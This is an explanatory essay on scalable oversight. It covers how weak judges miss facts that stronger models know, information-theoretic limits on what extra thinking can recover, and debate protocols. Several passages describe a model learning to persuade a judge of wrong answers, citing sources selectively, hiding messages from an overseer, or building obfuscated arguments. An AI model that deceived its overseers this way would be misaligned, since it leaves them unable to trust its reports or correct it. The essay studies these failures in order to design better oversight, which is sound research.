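# Knowledge gaps between weak overseers and strong models as a limit on scalable oversight

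## How an overseer can know less than the model it checks

Scalable oversight is the part of AI safety research that deals with supervising models more capable than whoever checks them. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) defines it as the problem of giving increasingly powerful models accurate training supervision. Its example is a language model that must read hundreds of pages of records to work out which laws a company has broken. The overseer is the person or model that checks such work, and the strong model is the more capable model being checked. An overseer is called a judge when it gives a verdict on a particular answer. In most experiments, the judge is a language model smaller or older than the one it checks.

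A judge can be weaker than a strong model in knowledge as well as reasoning. Language models learn many facts from their training text, and what a model can recall from its weights, without documents or search, is its parametric knowledge. (Here, "know" means only that the model can produce or use the fact.) A struggling judge is usually given more test-time compute, which is computation spent while answering or judging, such as longer reasoning or repeated sampling, with the weights unchanged. This may well correct a mistake in reasoning, but it is much less clear that it can supply a fact the judge never learned.

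### What a verdict does in training

Developers train language models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a question, a checker gives each one a reward, and an update to the weights makes the better-rewarded answers more likely. When the checker gives plain right-or-wrong verdicts, the reward r is 1 or 0. A widely used algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), then scores each answer against the others written for the same question:

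advantage = (r − mean of the group's rewards) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

If the judge passes one of four answers, the mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the passed answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and the other three get about −0.58 each. The calculation uses only the judge's verdicts, so if the judge passes a false answer and fails the true one, the update pushes the model toward the false answer as hard as it would have pushed toward the true one.

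*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty checkers, reports that the harm from a checker's mistakes depends on their pattern. Suppose a wrong answer passes with probability a, a right answer fails with probability b, and nothing else about the answer matters. A right answer then earns an average reward of 1 − b and a wrong one earns a, so the advantage of being right is J = 1 − a − b. With both error rates at 20%, J is 0.6, and the model still learns in the right direction, but from a weaker signal. At J = 0 the rewards don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and below zero the training favours wrong answers. Some models can tolerate many random mistakes. In one of the surveyed experiments, a model rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics test even though the experimenters had flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions during training, compared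 with 75.9% with clean rewards. Tolerance varies, however, and another model collapsed when 30% of the rewards were flipped.

A checker's mistakes are more dangerous when they follow a rule, because the model can learn the rule. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small models on decimal sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using a checker altered to pass any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "python", the model drifted into writing code-like text with an arbitrary number as its output. For the sum above, it gave about −33.05 instead of 79.637. Accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with the unaltered checker. They also found that accuracy can collapse even when the checker makes very few such mistakes at the start.

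Ignorance probably produces mistakes of this second kind. A judge that does not know a date will tend to pass any plausible one, and a model can easily learn to write plausible dates. The planted-word experiments do not test this directly. Closer evidence comes from a study Gupta and Joshi describe, in which a judge decided which items on a marking scheme each medical answer met. Under a weak judge, the share of newly credited items that were credited wrongly grew from 39% to 65% during training, while a strong judge showed no such trend. The weak judge may have reasoned worse as well as known less, so the result does not isolate the effect of knowledge.

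Developers also use verdicts outside training to score models, and a wrong verdict misleads them about what a model can do. Once a model is in use, the overseer is often a person deciding whether to accept a single answer, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes.

### One question in three versions

A judge might have to pass or fail a strong model's answers to questions about a small railway station that opened on 14 May 1887 and closed on 2 March 1931.

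In the calculation version, the question gives both dates, and the answer is the number of full years the station was open. The strong model answers 44. A hasty judge subtracts 1887 from 1931, gets 44 and accepts the answer. If it thinks a little longer, it will notice that the station closed in March, before the forty-fourth year ended in May, so the right answer is 43. A reasoning-bound error is a wrong verdict like this one, which the judge could correct by thinking longer about the information it already has.

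In the date version, the question is only when the station opened, and the strong model answers 14 June 1887. The judge has never seen the date. It knows roughly when railways began, so it could rule out 1587, but nothing it knows favours May over June. If the date is wrong and the judge passes it, the judge has made a knowledge-bound error, a wrong verdict that the missing fact would correct but more thinking would not. A judge that passes every plausible date is right whenever the strong model is right, which can make it look better than it is. Many experiments therefore report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of bad answers caught and the share of good answers passed. This judge catches 0% of bad answers and passes 100% of good ones, so it scores 50%, the same as random guessing.

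In the combined version, the question gives the closing date and asks for how many full years the station had been open. To judge the answer correctly, the judge now has to know the opening date and work out the full years between the two dates. A careful judge without the opening date cannot tell whether 43 or 44 is correct, so its error is knowledge-bound. A hasty judge that remembers the date still accepts 44, so its error is reasoning-bound. A third judge might be both ignorant and hasty. If it were given only the date, it would still just subtract the years and accept 44, and extra time alone would not supply the date. It needs both remedies to reach the correct verdict. Researchers who tried each remedy separately on judges like this one would find that neither helped, and might wrongly conclude that neither knowledge nor reasoning was the problem.

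Both definitions therefore apply to a particular judge facing a particular answer, so the same question can produce a knowledge-bound error in one judge and a reasoning-bound error in another. They also don't cover every wrong verdict. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) separates errors caused by limited knowledge or reasoning from biases, which are systematic preferences for features irrelevant to the task, and says earlier work often confused the two. A judge that favours long answers may accept a false one even though it knows the relevant fact and could do the sum.

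### Two gaps with nearly the same name

The generator–verifier gap is the distance between what a strong model can produce and what a separate, weaker judge can reliably check. It differs from the generation–verification gap, which is the tendency of a single model to recognise correct answers better than it produces them. Much of the optimism about using AI to check AI draws on the single-model gap, but scalable oversight has to deal with the gap between two models.

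Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, give a formula that covers both situations. Let J(f) be the average quality of the answers that model f writes (a different J from the one above). Let model g check them, and keep or give more weight to the answers g rates highly. Then

gap(f, g) = J(f's answers after g's filtering) − J(f)

If a generator f is right 40% of the time, and 60% of the answers that a checker g keeps are right, then gap(f, g) is 20 percentage points. Setting g equal to f gives the case where a model checks its own answers. The gap measures how much checking helps, so a small gap is a bad sign for oversight unless f was already nearly perfect. In the experiments, the gap shrank when the checker stayed fixed and the generator became more capable. When a smaller model checked a larger one, checking did not reliably improve accuracy.

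In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models both write and check answers in mathematics, general knowledge and language reasoning. Stronger generators made fewer mistakes, but checkers caught a substantially smaller share of them, while the share of right answers they passed rose only slightly. Because the study compares models by overall strength, it doesn't show how much of the effect comes from a lack of factual knowledge.

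There are at least three kinds of knowledge gap within one model. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) distinguishes them by what the model has to check.

The factual gap is the difference between recall and recognition. A person who cannot recall a name may still recognize it in a list, and a model that fails on "What is the capital of France?" may still answer correctly when asked whether the capital is Paris.

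The computational gap is the difference between solving a problem and checking a solution. Filling in a Sudoku can take a long time, but checking a completed grid only requires looking for repeated digits.

An overseer with an aesthetic knowledge gap can recognise fine work but can't produce it, like most readers of Shakespeare. Language models can likewise prefer a stronger model's writing to their own even when they can't match it.

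People often justify AI oversight with the rule that checking is easier than solving. The rule is safe only for computational problems, where the judge can find the evidence in the answer itself. A judge can check a completed Sudoku grid with a few short rules, but needs outside knowledge to check the answer "14 May 1887". Recognizing a fact may take a weaker memory than recalling it, but it still takes some memory, and Davidson and colleagues find that a model with too little exposure to a fact can neither produce it nor verify it. Song and colleagues tested models on trivia questions and found that a model's checks of its own answers improved accuracy by less than one percentage point, or not at all. They suggest that answering and checking both depend on whether the model has met the fact in training. Aesthetic judgments have no agreed measure of quality by which to call a verdict right.

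Davidson and colleagues write that for many problems solving is provably harder than checking. Most computer scientists believe the general form of this claim, that P does not equal NP, but it had no published proof at the end of November, when Basu and Sabin (2026) reported on it in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*. Oversight does not depend on a proof, because a completed Sudoku grid is quick to check either way. In practice, though, the judge must be able to carry out the check. When Song and colleagues had models filter their own attempts at four-by-four Sudokus, they found clear gains only in the largest models, of roughly 70 billion parameters. One of these solved 9% of the puzzles unaided and gained 17 points from filtering. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) argues that checkers which are accurate, cheap to run and hard to game exist today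 only in formal domains such as mathematical proof, program execution and the rules of games. Most questions people ask an adviser fall outside these domains.

### Informed oversight and inaccessible information

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described this problem in 2016 and called it informed oversight. If an overseer trains an agent by rewarding its actions, the overseer must be able to find out what the agent knows about how good each action is. Otherwise the agent can earn rewards for actions that only look good. In Christiano's example, an agent that is supposed to make original art might copy a work the overseer has never seen, and the overseer would reward the copy. The overseer needs the facts that bear on the action but doesn't need to fully understand how the agent works.

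An overseer can be cleverer than the agent it checks and still miss something the agent knows. Arbital's *Informed oversight*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, explains that in choosing its action, the agent "may think thoughts" that the overseer does not. Suppose the agent solves a whole Sudoku and hands over only part of the grid. Even an overseer that has found other solutions may not be able to tell whether this fragment belongs to one. Or suppose the agent must draw a picture of a cat with no secret message hidden in it. The overseer cannot tell which pictures are clean, so it has to reward them all alike. A commenter on the entry noted that the Sudoku agent, unlike the one drawing the cat, can justify its answer by showing the rest of the grid, so the overseer need only reward it for doing so. No short proof shows that a picture has no hidden message, although a message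 that is there can be exposed.

In 2020 Christiano generalised the worry as a problem of inaccessible information. He counted information as accessible if people can check it directly, given other accessible information, or if a model trained to report checkable things would also come to report it. For instance, a model trained to forecast the next day might also forecast the next month. Everything else is inaccessible. Alice's next words are accessible because one can wait and hear them, but her thoughts may not be, even if a model has a detailed picture of them and uses it to predict her words. Training the model to give consistent, credible answers about Alice's thoughts might not solve the problem, because a well-informed model could meet that standard as well as an honest one by working out which answers its trainers would find most believable. Later work on this problem is called eliciting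 latent knowledge.

The judge does not know when the railway station opened, but somebody with the right timetable could look it up, so the date is not inaccessible in Christiano's sense. Experiments on oversight nearly always use facts like this, because the experimenter needs an answer key to score the judge. In Christiano's harder case, nobody has the answer.

### The thesis in numbered premises

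The argument that knowledge gaps limit scalable oversight can be set out as four premises and a conclusion.

1. Training, evaluation and everyday use rely on verdicts from overseers that, on many questions, know less than the strong model they check.
2. On those questions, most wrong verdicts are knowledge-bound.
3. More test-time compute lets a judge work out what follows from the facts it already has, and adds no new facts.
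4. The missing facts must therefore come from outside the judge, and the nearest source is often the strong model itself, whose word the judge cannot simply take.

More thinking time will not correct most of these wrong verdicts. Oversight will improve only to the extent that some method gives the judge the missing facts and good reason to believe them.

The argument depends heavily on the word "most" in premise 2. Suppose that of 100 wrong verdicts, 60 are knowledge-bound, 30 are reasoning-bound and 10 need both remedies. Thinking time alone can then correct at most 30. If 30 were knowledge-bound and 60 reasoning-bound, it could correct up to 60 and would be worth spending money on. The proportions surely differ between subjects, and biased verdicts would also have to be subtracted from the total.

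Premise 3 is less obvious than it sounds, because it depends on what a judge "already has". A model may hold a fact in its weights but fail to recall it at the first attempt. If longer reasoning brings the fact out, the error was reasoning-bound, even though it looked like ignorance. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) offers modest support for the premise. Reasoning helped judges in mathematics and coding, where there were steps to check, but on factual recall, judges with and without reasoning usually agreed. That agreement could mean either that both lacked the fact or that both knew it.

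## The formal argument that more thinking cannot supply missing facts

Premise 3, that thinking longer adds no new facts, has a mathematical version. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) treats a model's extra thinking as processing what its weights already contain, so a standard theorem of information theory limits what that thinking can achieve. The result concerns models that answer questions, but with a small change it also covers models that judge.

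### Measuring knowledge in bits

Mutual information measures how much one thing reveals about another. It is usually measured in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Suppose someone knows only that the railway station opened on one of 1,000 equally likely days. A helper who tells them which half of the period contains the date gives them one bit. The initial uncertainty is log₂ 1,000, or 9.97 bits, so about ten such halvings would settle the date. A reply unrelated to the date carries zero bits about it, regardless of length. A tip that is right slightly more often than chance carries a fraction of a bit.

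I(A; B) is the average drop in uncertainty about A when one learns B, and I(A; B | c) is the same quantity for a given question c. By the data-processing inequality, if someone computes C from B alone, C cannot carry more information about A than B does. For example, a detective can spend days enlarging and sharpening a blurred photograph of a number plate, and the result may be easier to read, but it can't contain more information about the plate than the original photograph does.

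### Thinking as processing

Zhao and colleagues begin with what they call arbitrary facts. Each question has a finite set of candidate answers, and the true answer A is equally likely to be any of them. The answers to different questions are independent, so learning one fact reveals nothing about another. Strangers' birthdays roughly fit this description.

They then define compute-only scaling. A method with a budget of k steps sends the model k queries, each of which may depend on the earlier replies, and turns the whole transcript T into a final answer R. The definition covers long chains of reasoning, as well as sampling many answers and taking a vote. It even allows the method to read off the probabilities that the model gives to different answers. It excludes search, documents and other models, and the weights, W, do not change. Information about the truth can then reach the final answer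 by only one route:

A → W → T → R

The truth affects the training text and so the weights, the weights produce the transcript, and the transcript determines the answer. To apply the data-processing inequality, Zhao and colleagues have to show that the truth has no other way into the transcript. They do this one step at a time. The method chooses each query by looking only at the question and the transcript so far, and the model's reply depends only on its weights and the query. So with the weights given, any particular transcript is equally probable whatever the true answer is. It follows that

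I(A; R | c) ≤ I(A; T | c) ≤ I(A; W | c)

The budget k does not appear on the right, so the ceiling is the same for ten words of reasoning as for ten million.

The station has only one opening date, so the theory defines the information the weights hold about it using hypothetical worlds where the station opened on different days. The measure is how much the weights produced by the same training process depend on the date. If no training text mentions the station and no other fact bears on the date, the weights hold zero bits about it.

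### From missing bits to an error rate

Fano's inequality converts a shortage of information into a minimum error rate. If there are m equally likely candidates and the weights hold I bits about the answer, then

error rate ≥ 1 − (I + 1) ÷ log₂ m

With 1,000 candidates and one bit of information, this gives 1 − 2 ÷ 9.97, so the model must be wrong at least about 80% of the time, no matter how long it thinks. The formula slightly understates the minimum error rate. The added 1 comes from rounding up the uncertainty about whether the answer is right to its maximum, one bit, in the proof. Without the rounding, the minimum is 83.5%. A model reaches this minimum if its best guess is right 16.5% of the time and, when that guess is wrong, each of the other dates is equally likely to be correct.

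The bound counts "I don't know" as an error, but Zhao and colleagues also derive a version that counts only wrong answers. In the example, the model can be right on at most about 20% of questions. If it attempts 90% of them, it must answer at least about 70% of all questions wrong. If it attempts only 30%, that figure may be as low as about 10%. So if longer thinking makes a model more willing to answer without making it more accurate, the model will give more wrong answers. The theorem doesn't establish whether longer thinking has this effect, which is an empirical question.

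Some candidates may also be more likely than others. Suppose one date has a 90% chance of being right and the other 999 share the remaining 10%. The starting uncertainty is then only about 1.5 bits, and a model with no information of its own can be right 90% of the time by always naming that date. Judges are often in a similar position, because most of a strong model's answers may be right.

### Extending the theorem to verdicts

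Zhao and colleagues state the theorem for answers only. To extend it to verdicts, we define C as 1 if the strong model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. C replaces the true answer A, and the judge's weights replace the answering model's. If the judge sees the question and the strong model's answer once, at the start, and can ask nothing more, the same proof shows that its verdict cannot carry more information about C than the judge's weights held, given the question and the strong model's answer.

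Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, proves a closely related result by treating a checker as a channel from a hidden fact, whether the answer is right, to a verdict. No series of checkers working from the same evidence can be more reliable than the best possible decision based on that evidence. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) likewise predicts that more capable judges still cannot recover a distinction missing from their input.

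The error bound needs more care. A verdict has only two possible values, and log₂ 2 is 1, so the formula above becomes "error rate ≥ −I", which is true of any judge. The rounding in the proof has swallowed the whole bound. The binary version keeps the exact term:

h(error rate) ≥ H(C) − I

Here H(C) is the uncertainty about C before the judge uses any information of its own, and h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂ (1 − e) is the uncertainty, in bits, of an event with probability e. h(e) rises from 0 when e is 0 to 1 when e is 50%. If the strong model's answer is as likely to be right as wrong, H(C) is one bit. If the judge has 0.1 bit of information, h(error rate) must then be at least 0.9, so the error rate must be at least about 32%. The minimum error rate is 50% with no information and 11% with half a bit.

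A judge therefore needs much less information than a model that has to produce the answer. Naming one date out of 1,000 takes almost ten bits, but judging a proposed date perfectly takes at most one, and even a tenth of a bit can raise a judge's accuracy from 50% to 68%. This makes oversight easier, but it doesn't help a judge that has no information at all.

### How raw accuracy hides ignorance

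Suppose a strong model is right 90% of the time. One judge accepts everything. Another passes 80% of the right answers and catches 80% of the wrong ones. The lazy judge has the higher raw accuracy:

| | Accepts everything | Right 80% of the time on both kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Raw accuracy | 90% | 80% |
| Wrong answers caught | 0% | 80% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 80% |
| Information in the verdict | 0 bits | about 0.1 bit |
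| Advantage of being right in training (J) | 0 | 0.6 |
| Odds that a passed answer is right | 9 to 1 | 36 to 1 |

The last row uses the rule that Aksu's report is named after. A pass from a judge multiplies the odds that an answer is right by the judge's pass rate for right answers divided by its pass rate for wrong ones. This ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4 for the careful judge and 1 for the lazy one.

If the answer also passed a second judge of the same quality, with independent mistakes, the odds would rise to 144 to 1. Asking one judge many times adds less, because a model's repeated verdicts share its knowledge gaps. Aksu shows that if the correlation between votes is 0.1, the vote share of a thousand voters is no steadier than that of about ten independent ones. On questions where shared ignorance makes each vote more likely wrong than right, adding votes makes the wrong verdict more likely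 to win.

### How far expert labels can correct a judge

Developers can correct a judge's scores by having experts label a sample of answers. Suppose the judge passes 85% of a model's 10,000 answers. Experts check another 200 and find that the judge passed 86% of these, although only 80% were right. The judge overstated accuracy by six points on this sample, so the corrected estimate of the model's accuracy is 79%.

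Such corrections are known as debiasing. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, proved that when the judge is no more accurate than the model it scores, no debiasing method can reduce the number of expert labels needed by more than half, even if the judge's verdicts are free and unlimited. At best, 200 labels plus the judge's verdicts give an estimate as precise as 400 labels alone. Debiasing multiplies the effective number of labels by at most 1 ÷ (1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. Under the paper's conditions, ρ² cannot exceed one half, which limits the factor to two. For the careful judge in the table, ρ² is only about 0.17, so 200 labels would be equivalent to at most about 240.

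The limit is tighter when the model correctly answers every question the judge does, plus others. For example, a judge might mark answers to 100 true-or-false questions by comparing them with its own, which are right on 70. Model X is right on those 70 and 10 others, and model Y on those 70 and 20 others. Two wrong answers to a true-or-false question must be the same, so X agrees with the judge on 90 questions and Y on only 80. The judge therefore ranks X first, although Y is better. Dorner and colleagues prove that a judge of this kind always reverses the ranking of such models, and that adding its verdicts to a set of expert labels is worth at most 12.5% more expert labels.

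The factor-of-two limit rests on several assumptions. Scores are pass or fail, and every question has the same chance of entering the sample. The correction method must be right on average and can use only the scores, not the content of the questions. The judge's rate of agreement with the truth must lie between 50% and the evaluated model's own score, which fits tasks where judging is about as hard as answering. Where checking is much easier, as with a completed Sudoku, a weak model may judge better than the strong model solves, and the factor can exceed two. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, for instance, the limit for the standard correction method rises to four. The method corrects only a model's average score. It does not identify which unlabelled answers are wrong, so it cannot correct the individual verdicts that training and everyday use depend on.

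### Where the argument fails

Real facts are rarely as isolated as arbitrary ones. If a judge has learned that a branch line opened on 14 May 1887 and that a station was one of its original stops, it can work out the station's opening date without having read it. The data-processing inequality still holds, but the limit it sets is higher because the judge's weights contained information about the date. Inference can be even more useful for catching wrong answers, since one contradiction with a known fact is enough to rule an answer out. For example, a judge that remembers a report of a passenger boarding at the station in May 1887 can reject 14 June as the opening date.

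The ceiling also describes what an ideal reader could extract from the weights, and real judges may fall far short of it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020). In principle the message carries as much information as the plain text, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, but a reader with ordinary means learns almost nothing from it. Xu and colleagues therefore define usable information as how much a limited class of predictors can improve its predictions by seeing something. Computation can create usable information, for example by decrypting the message.

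Zhao and colleagues therefore distinguish two regimes. In the information-limited regime, the model has too little information about the answer for any amount of thinking to help. In the compute-limited regime, it has enough information but has not fully extracted or used it, so more thinking can help. Many questions involve both. They write the answer to such a question as f(c, K), where K is the required background knowledge and f is the reasoning. In the combined version of the station question, K is the opening date and f is the count of full years.

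Language models are often compute-limited. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if a model could supply it, without thinking, after reading the text just before it in the article. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95–98% of the facts, but without thinking they failed to recall a quarter to a third of them when asked in other ways. In models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40–65% of the encoded facts that the models could not recall without it, compared with 5–20% of the facts that were not encoded.

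Much of what looks like ignorance in a judge may therefore be failed recall, which makes the error reasoning-bound. Judges may also have an advantage, because Calderon and colleagues found that models could often pick the right answer from a list when they could not produce it themselves. But a judge usually sees only one proposed answer. Judges also tend to be smaller than the models in these headline results. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the largest model did not encode 23% of the facts, and the smallest did not encode 85%. Wikipedia covers relatively prominent facts, so the figures for obscure ones are probably worse.

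Computation alone can help a model recall facts, as an experiment with meaningless text shows. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. Accuracy on a hard trivia test rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2%. The filler contains no facts, so the model must have made better use of what it already knew. Part of the gain might have come from switching on the reasoning mode, but repeating the sentence worked better than writing it once. More filler helped up to about 2,000 tokens (short pieces of text), then began to hurt. Real reasoning helped more than filler, mainly because the model recalled related facts that led it to the answer. When it invented those related facts, its final answer was more likely to be wrong.

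The same distinction explains how a model can improve by checking its own work. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, accept that a model cannot create information it does not have, but argue that it can learn to give its better answers more often. Such gains may run out quickly. When Song and colleagues had models repeatedly filter and learn from their own answers, the benefit of filtering fell to zero within a few rounds.

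The theorem proves that there is a ceiling but does not show how close a particular judge is to it. This is a serious weakness in practice, because nobody can directly measure how many bits a judge's weights hold about a given answer. If thinking helps, some of the information was already there, but if it doesn't, the judge may either lack the fact or hold it in a form that this kind of thinking doesn't reach.

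A model can also use extra compute to search, which the compute-only definition excludes. Zhao and colleagues cover this case by adding an outside source O to the chain, which raises the ceiling from I(A; W | c) to I(A; (W, O) | c). Longer thinking then gives the model time to look up more and use more of what it finds. In their test of GPT-5 mini, more thinking raised accuracy when the model had a search tool and left it unchanged without one.

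The outside source can be the strong model itself. The theorem applied to verdicts only because the judge could not ask questions after seeing the answer. Once the judge can question the strong model, the transcript contains that model's replies, and the ceiling includes any information in the model's weights about whether its answer is right. Every remedy that has the strong model explain, cite, debate or reveal what it knows relies on the judge getting information this way.

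A higher ceiling does not guarantee that the information gets through, because the strong model now controls the channel. A printed timetable shows everyone the same date, but a strong model composes its replies for the judge, perhaps after training that rewarded it whenever a judge accepted its answer. Its replies carry information about whether its answer is right only if they tend to differ between right and wrong answers. Suppose it can defend 95% of its right answers convincingly. If it can do the same for 95% of its wrong answers, a convincing defence leaves the odds that the answer is right unchanged. If it can do so for only 19% of its wrong answers, a convincing defence multiplies those odds by five. A judge that doesn't know which case applies cannot tell how much weight to give the defence.

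## What theory says about learning from a better-informed model that may not be honest

How much a judge can learn from a strong model's defence depends on what the model gains by convincing the judge and how much of the defence the judge can check. Economists have studied this problem since the 1980s, with human experts in place of AI models. Their results explain why a citation can help a judge in ways an explanation often cannot.

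### Statements the judge cannot check

In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published a model of cheap talk, statements that the speaker loses nothing by making and the listener cannot check. In the model, an expert tells a listener whatever he likes about something only the expert knows, and the listener then chooses an action. The listener knows that the expert would prefer a somewhat different action from the one that is best for the listener.

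Suppose an appraiser knows the quality of a painting, which is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100, and a buyer has to score it. The buyer wants the score to equal the quality, but the appraiser wants it to be 10 points higher. Each one's loss is the square of the difference between the actual score and the score they want. If the buyer believed the appraiser's number, the appraiser would report the quality plus 10. If she subtracted 10 to compensate, he would add 20, and so on, so she cannot learn the exact quality from his reports.

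The most informative stable arrangement has only two messages, "below 30" and "above 30", to which the buyer responds with scores of 15 and 65. When the quality is exactly 30, the appraiser would like a score of 40, which is halfway between 15 and 65, so he doesn't care which message he sends. For any better painting he prefers 65 and for any worse one he prefers 15, so he has no reason to lie. If he wanted only 2 extra points, a stable arrangement could have five informative messages. If he wanted 25 or more, the buyer could learn nothing from his messages and would do best to ignore them.

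A strong model can be in a worse position than any of these appraisers. If training rewards the model whenever a judge approves its answer, any wording that made approval more likely would increase the reward equally for right and wrong answers. Training would teach the model to use that wording for both, so the judge could learn nothing from it.

This conclusion applies to a speaker that has fully adapted to its incentives. Real models have usually had some training that rewards honesty, and they may defend wrong answers less skilfully than right ones. Their unchecked statements can therefore carry some information, though probably less as training against the same judge continues.

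### Evidence the judge can check

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 that the outcome is very different when the expert can prove what he says. He can stay silent, but he cannot forge evidence. Suppose his answers come in four equally likely grades, 1 to 4, and he holds a document proving the grade of each answer. The judge wants to grade accurately, and the expert wants a high grade.

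If the expert never showed any documents, the judge would give every answer the average grade, 2.5. The expert would then do better to show the document whenever the answer was a 3 or a 4. With only 1s and 2s left undocumented, the judge would give those answers 1.5, so the expert would do better to show the document for a 2 as well. In the end, only 1s come without documents, so the judge learns every grade, even though the expert would always like a higher one.

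The argument works only if the judge knows that the document exists. In 1985 Ronald Dye analysed experts who sometimes have no evidence to show. If the expert in the example has no document half the time, he can withhold the documents for his 1s and 2s, and the judge can't tell these answers from the ones that have no document. Silence then earns him about 2.2, which is more than he would get by proving that an answer is a 2.

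A citation the judge can open is the kind of evidence Grossman and Milgrom studied. If a strong model gives 14 June 1887 as the railway station's opening date and cites a page of a railway history, the judge can read the page and find a date in May instead. If the model cites no source for a date that reference books normally record, the judge can count that against the answer.

A bare explanation is often more cheap talk. The model might write that a station opened in June because the contractor finished late, but a judge that has never seen the opening date will not know about the contractor either. The judge can check an explanation when its steps follow from information the judge already has, such as a count of the full years between two given dates. Explanations should therefore help more with reasoning-bound errors than with knowledge-bound ones.

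A citation that the judge can't look up is also cheap talk. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), the judge of a mathematical solution has no search tool, and its instructions warn that the model may cite results that do not exist. A solution may use standard undergraduate mathematics without proof, but the judge must mark it incorrect if it relies on an advanced outside result without proving it. This rule counts missing evidence against the speaker, as in Milgrom's argument, but it also rejects correct answers that rely on real advanced theorems without proving them.

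Genuine sources can also mislead. Suppose two old timetables give the May date and a third misprints it as June. A model could cite only the third, and a judge that did not know about the other two would believe it. Milgrom and John Roberts pointed out in 1986 that competition can help, because an opponent with the opposite interest has good reason to produce the documents the first speaker left out. The judge can then manage with less suspicion and less knowledge of what evidence exists.

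### Debate as a descent to one small claim

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a similar kind of competition for AI. Two models argue for opposing answers, and a human judge decides which has the better case. Irving and his colleagues measured the method's power using complexity theory, which sorts questions by the resources needed to answer them. In this theory, an amount of time or memory is "practical" if it grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length.

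A judge working alone can settle the questions in the class P, which can be answered in a practical amount of time. If a single, more powerful adviser provides a written proof, the judge can settle the questions in NP. If two such advisers debate and both argue perfectly, the same judge can settle any question in PSPACE. This class contains every question a computer could answer with a practical amount of memory, even if it had to run for longer than the age of the universe.

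The proof works by narrowing the dispute. Suppose one debater, Alice, claims that a program prints "yes" after 1,048,576 steps, and the other, Bob, denies it. The judge has no time to run the program.

1. Alice writes down the contents of the computer's memory at the halfway point. She is now making two claims: that the program reaches this state from the start in 524,288 steps, and that it gets from this state to "yes" in another 524,288.
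2. Bob names the half he believes is false, and Alice has to defend it in the same way, by giving the state at its midpoint.
3. After 20 rounds of halving, the disputed stretch is a single step.
4. The judge checks whether that step follows the program's rules. If it does, Alice wins, and if it doesn't, Bob wins.

If Alice's original claim is false, no midpoint she invents can make both halves true. If Bob knows the real computation, he can always name a false half, so the debate ends at a false step. If her claim is true, she can give the real midpoints, and every half Bob might name is true.

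The judge in a debate has very little to read. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines debate query complexity as the number of bits a judge must inspect to decide a debate correctly. In one of the paper's protocols, Alice writes out the result of every elementary operation in a computation, and Bob points to one that he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's pointer, the result of that operation and its two inputs. For a computation of about a million operations, the pointer takes 20 bits and the other three items take one bit each, for a total of 23.

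Researchers have proved that if debate can settle a type of question efficiently, the judge needs to inspect only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length. They also proved that when the answer depends on every bit of the question, the judge can't do much better than this, even by choosing at random what to read.

### When neither debater can find the flaw

These results assume that Bob always knows which half is false. In 2020 the researcher Beth Barnes described arguments where he does not know this, which is now called the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest Alice presents a long argument with a mistake somewhere in it. Bob knows that the conclusion is false but cannot find the mistake.

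For example, Alice might claim that a 600-digit number is prime because it has no factor in the lower half of the possible range and none in the upper half. Bob can run a quick test that proves the number is not prime, but the test does not find a factor, so he can't tell which half to challenge. If the range contains only one factor and he guesses each time, his chance of choosing the correct half in all of the first 20 rounds is about one in a million. Alice can make her argument without knowing where the factor is either.

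In 2023, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a partial solution called doubly-efficient debate. It applies only to questions that an honest debater can answer by carrying out an explicit procedure in a practical amount of time. Bob can then rerun Alice's procedure and point to a step where she departs from it, and an honest debater can win even against an opponent with far more computing power. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) points out that this covers a more limited class of problems. Much expert judgment does not follow a procedure that anyone could write out.

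In 2025 the same three researchers introduced prover-estimator debate. Alice splits her claim into sub-claims, and Bob gives each one a probability instead of having to find the flaw. Alice must choose a sub-claim and say whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. If her argument has 1,000 steps and one mistake that she can't locate, Bob can give every step a 99.9% chance of being correct, and she won't know which figure to challenge. If the steps are independent, those figures imply only a 37% chance that the whole argument is sound.

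The guarantee requires stability, meaning that small errors about the sub-claims must not overturn the conclusion. A long chain in which every step is essential is not stable, so the guarantee doesn't cover it even when every step is sound. Irving adds that Alice must also know how to answer her own sub-claims correctly.

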